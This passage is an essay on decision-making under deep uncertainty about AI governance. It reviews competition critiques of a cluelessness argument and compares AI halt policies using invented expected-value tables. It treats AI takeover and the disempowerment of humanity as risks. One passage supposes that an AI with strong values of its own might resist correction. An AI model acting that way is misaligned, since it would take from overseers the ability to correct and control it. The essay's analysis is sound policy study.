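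In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, which drew 76 essays. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument about third options and random choice. Suppose there are two reasonable sets of probabilities, one pessimistic about AI and one pessimistic about enforcers:

| | Pessimistic about AI | Pessimistic about enforcers |
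|---|---|---|
| Enforce | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Refrain | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A poor half-measure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin between enforcing and refraining | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the coin toss isn't available, the maximality rule permits the half-measure because neither enforcing nor refraining beats it in both columns, even though it is never the best option. When the coin toss is available, it beats the half-measure in both columns, so even someone who accepts a whole set of probabilities can prefer one act to another. Thornley suggests ruling out options that aren't best on any set of probabilities and choosing one that is uniquely best on some set.

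The judges praised this argument in *Results cluelessness critiques competition* but hadn't significantly changed their minds. One objected that an act could be best on one set of probabilities and terrible on another. For example, someone's best option might be to keep working for a relatively responsible AI laboratory on one set, and to leave and campaign for a pause on another. Thornley's method would rule out badly designed compromises on AI control but leave both enforcing and refraining as candidates. A half-measure worth 0.7 in both columns would also beat the coin toss.

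Magnus Vinding shared second place with an essay that replaces yes-or-no preferences with degrees of preference. One of his measures divides the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Enforcement's range of 0.6 to 0.95 has a midpoint of 0.775, and refraining's range of 0.28 to 0.8 has one of 0.54. The measure is about 0.54 in favour of enforcement, where 1 would mean that the ranges just touch. This gives the government some guidance, which the maximality rule did not.

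The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If enforcement also has a 30% chance of causing a war that leaves nothing, the measure drops to about 0.01. If there is no war but the highest reasonable t is 70% rather than 40%, the measure drops to about 0.15. These figures support one judge's main worry, that the edges of any such range are hopelessly fuzzy.

The other second-place essay defends "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and acting on the rest. In its version, an act is preferable if it is better for some person and not worse for anyone, leaving out people whose interests we can't assess. For AI control, this would give most of the weight to people now alive, since we know something about how a war, a takeover or a police state would affect them. But the judges doubted it would give much guidance, because most acts help some far-future people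 and harm others. Enforcement also helps some living people and harms others, so bracketing wouldn't settle the choice even if future people didn't count.

### Actions that suit several views

Even if nobody can settle whether enforcement is better than refraining, some actions may do fairly well either way. The table compares five policies at the two values of q used earlier. Tyranny again has a value of 0, and a halt that lapses leaves the world as it would have been without the halt.

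| Policy | Expected value (q = 25%) | Expected value (q = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| No halt, AI rule worth 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| No halt, AI rule worth 0.4 because of better AI values | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Permanent halt, 40% chance of tyranny | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reversible halt, 50% chance of lapsing, otherwise 10% chance of tyranny | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Reversible halt with better AI values | 0.88 | 0.68 |

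The last policy does best in both columns. If tyranny is worth −1, the permanent halt falls to 0.2, but the reversible halt with better AI values falls only to about 0.83 and 0.63. These figures are invented and leave out war, but they show why someone unsure about q might combine the two measures.

A reversible halt protects better against tyranny than a permanent one, but less well against AI. If the halt lapses, that is a modest setback for someone who puts q at 25% but close to a disaster for someone who puts it at 90%. At 90%, the reversible halt is better than the permanent one only if it reduces the risk of tyranny a good deal. The table may understate the value of reversible halts, because researchers could make AI safer during a halt, so q might be lower when it ended. It may also overstate their value if chips and training methods kept improving. Forethought's recommendation of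 explicitly temporary commitments therefore makes most sense when the extra time is used for safety research.

Better AI values help because they improve the outcome of failure. Forethought's *Supplement* suggests choosing goals for AI that would lead to a good future even if alignment failed and a superintelligence disempowered humanity. If alignment succeeded, the same goals should lead towards what MacAskill calls viatopia, a state of the world in which existential risk is low, many moral views can thrive, and society can work out what the best future would be before committing to one.

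MIRI's researchers would object that nobody knows how to install such goals. If they are right, the effort achieves little, but it needn't do much harm. It could do harm in two ways. First, an AI with strong values of its own might be less willing to accept correction, which would raise q. In the table, with q starting at 25%, the improvement from 0.2 to 0.4 is worthwhile unless it raises q above 33%. Second, the attempt to instil good values could be a near miss. If it created even a 4% chance of an AI ruler worth −5, that would cancel the gain. People who fear mass suffering will therefore want safeguards first, such as a simple fallback goal.

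Spreading authority among several governments makes capture less likely but coordination harder. Suppose it reduces t from 30% to 15%. With T at 0, this is worthwhile unless it adds more than about an 18% chance of a war that leaves nothing. That is a large margin, and reducing concentrated human power is among the actions Forethought calls promising. But dispersal doesn't protect digital minds from private cruelty, and rival AI systems might threaten one another with atrocities. It therefore appeals more to people who fear a single tyrant than to people whose main concern is suffering, unless the governments also agree on some limits that apply everywhere.

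Research into t and q could be useful on almost any view that allows the numbers to guide action. Suppose q is 50%, so refraining is worth 0.6, and t is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, so enforcement is also worth 0.6 on average. A government that learned t before deciding would enforce if it was 10%, for a value of 0.9, and refrain if it was 70%, for a value of 0.6. Its expected value would rise to 0.75 without any change in the risks themselves. The gain would shrink if the research took so long that enforcement was no longer possible, or if the later halt had to be much harsher.

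DiGiovanni wouldn't accept that any of these actions is better on impartial grounds, because each has effects that nobody has foreseen. Temporary controls might teach states to hide their projects, for instance, and AI systems with admirable values might persuade people to hand over power too early. A government that agreed would have to rely on narrower duties. It would still have ordinary reasons not to bomb a country that hadn't attacked it or spy on everyone it governs, but these can conflict with its duty to protect its citizens from anything likely to kill them.
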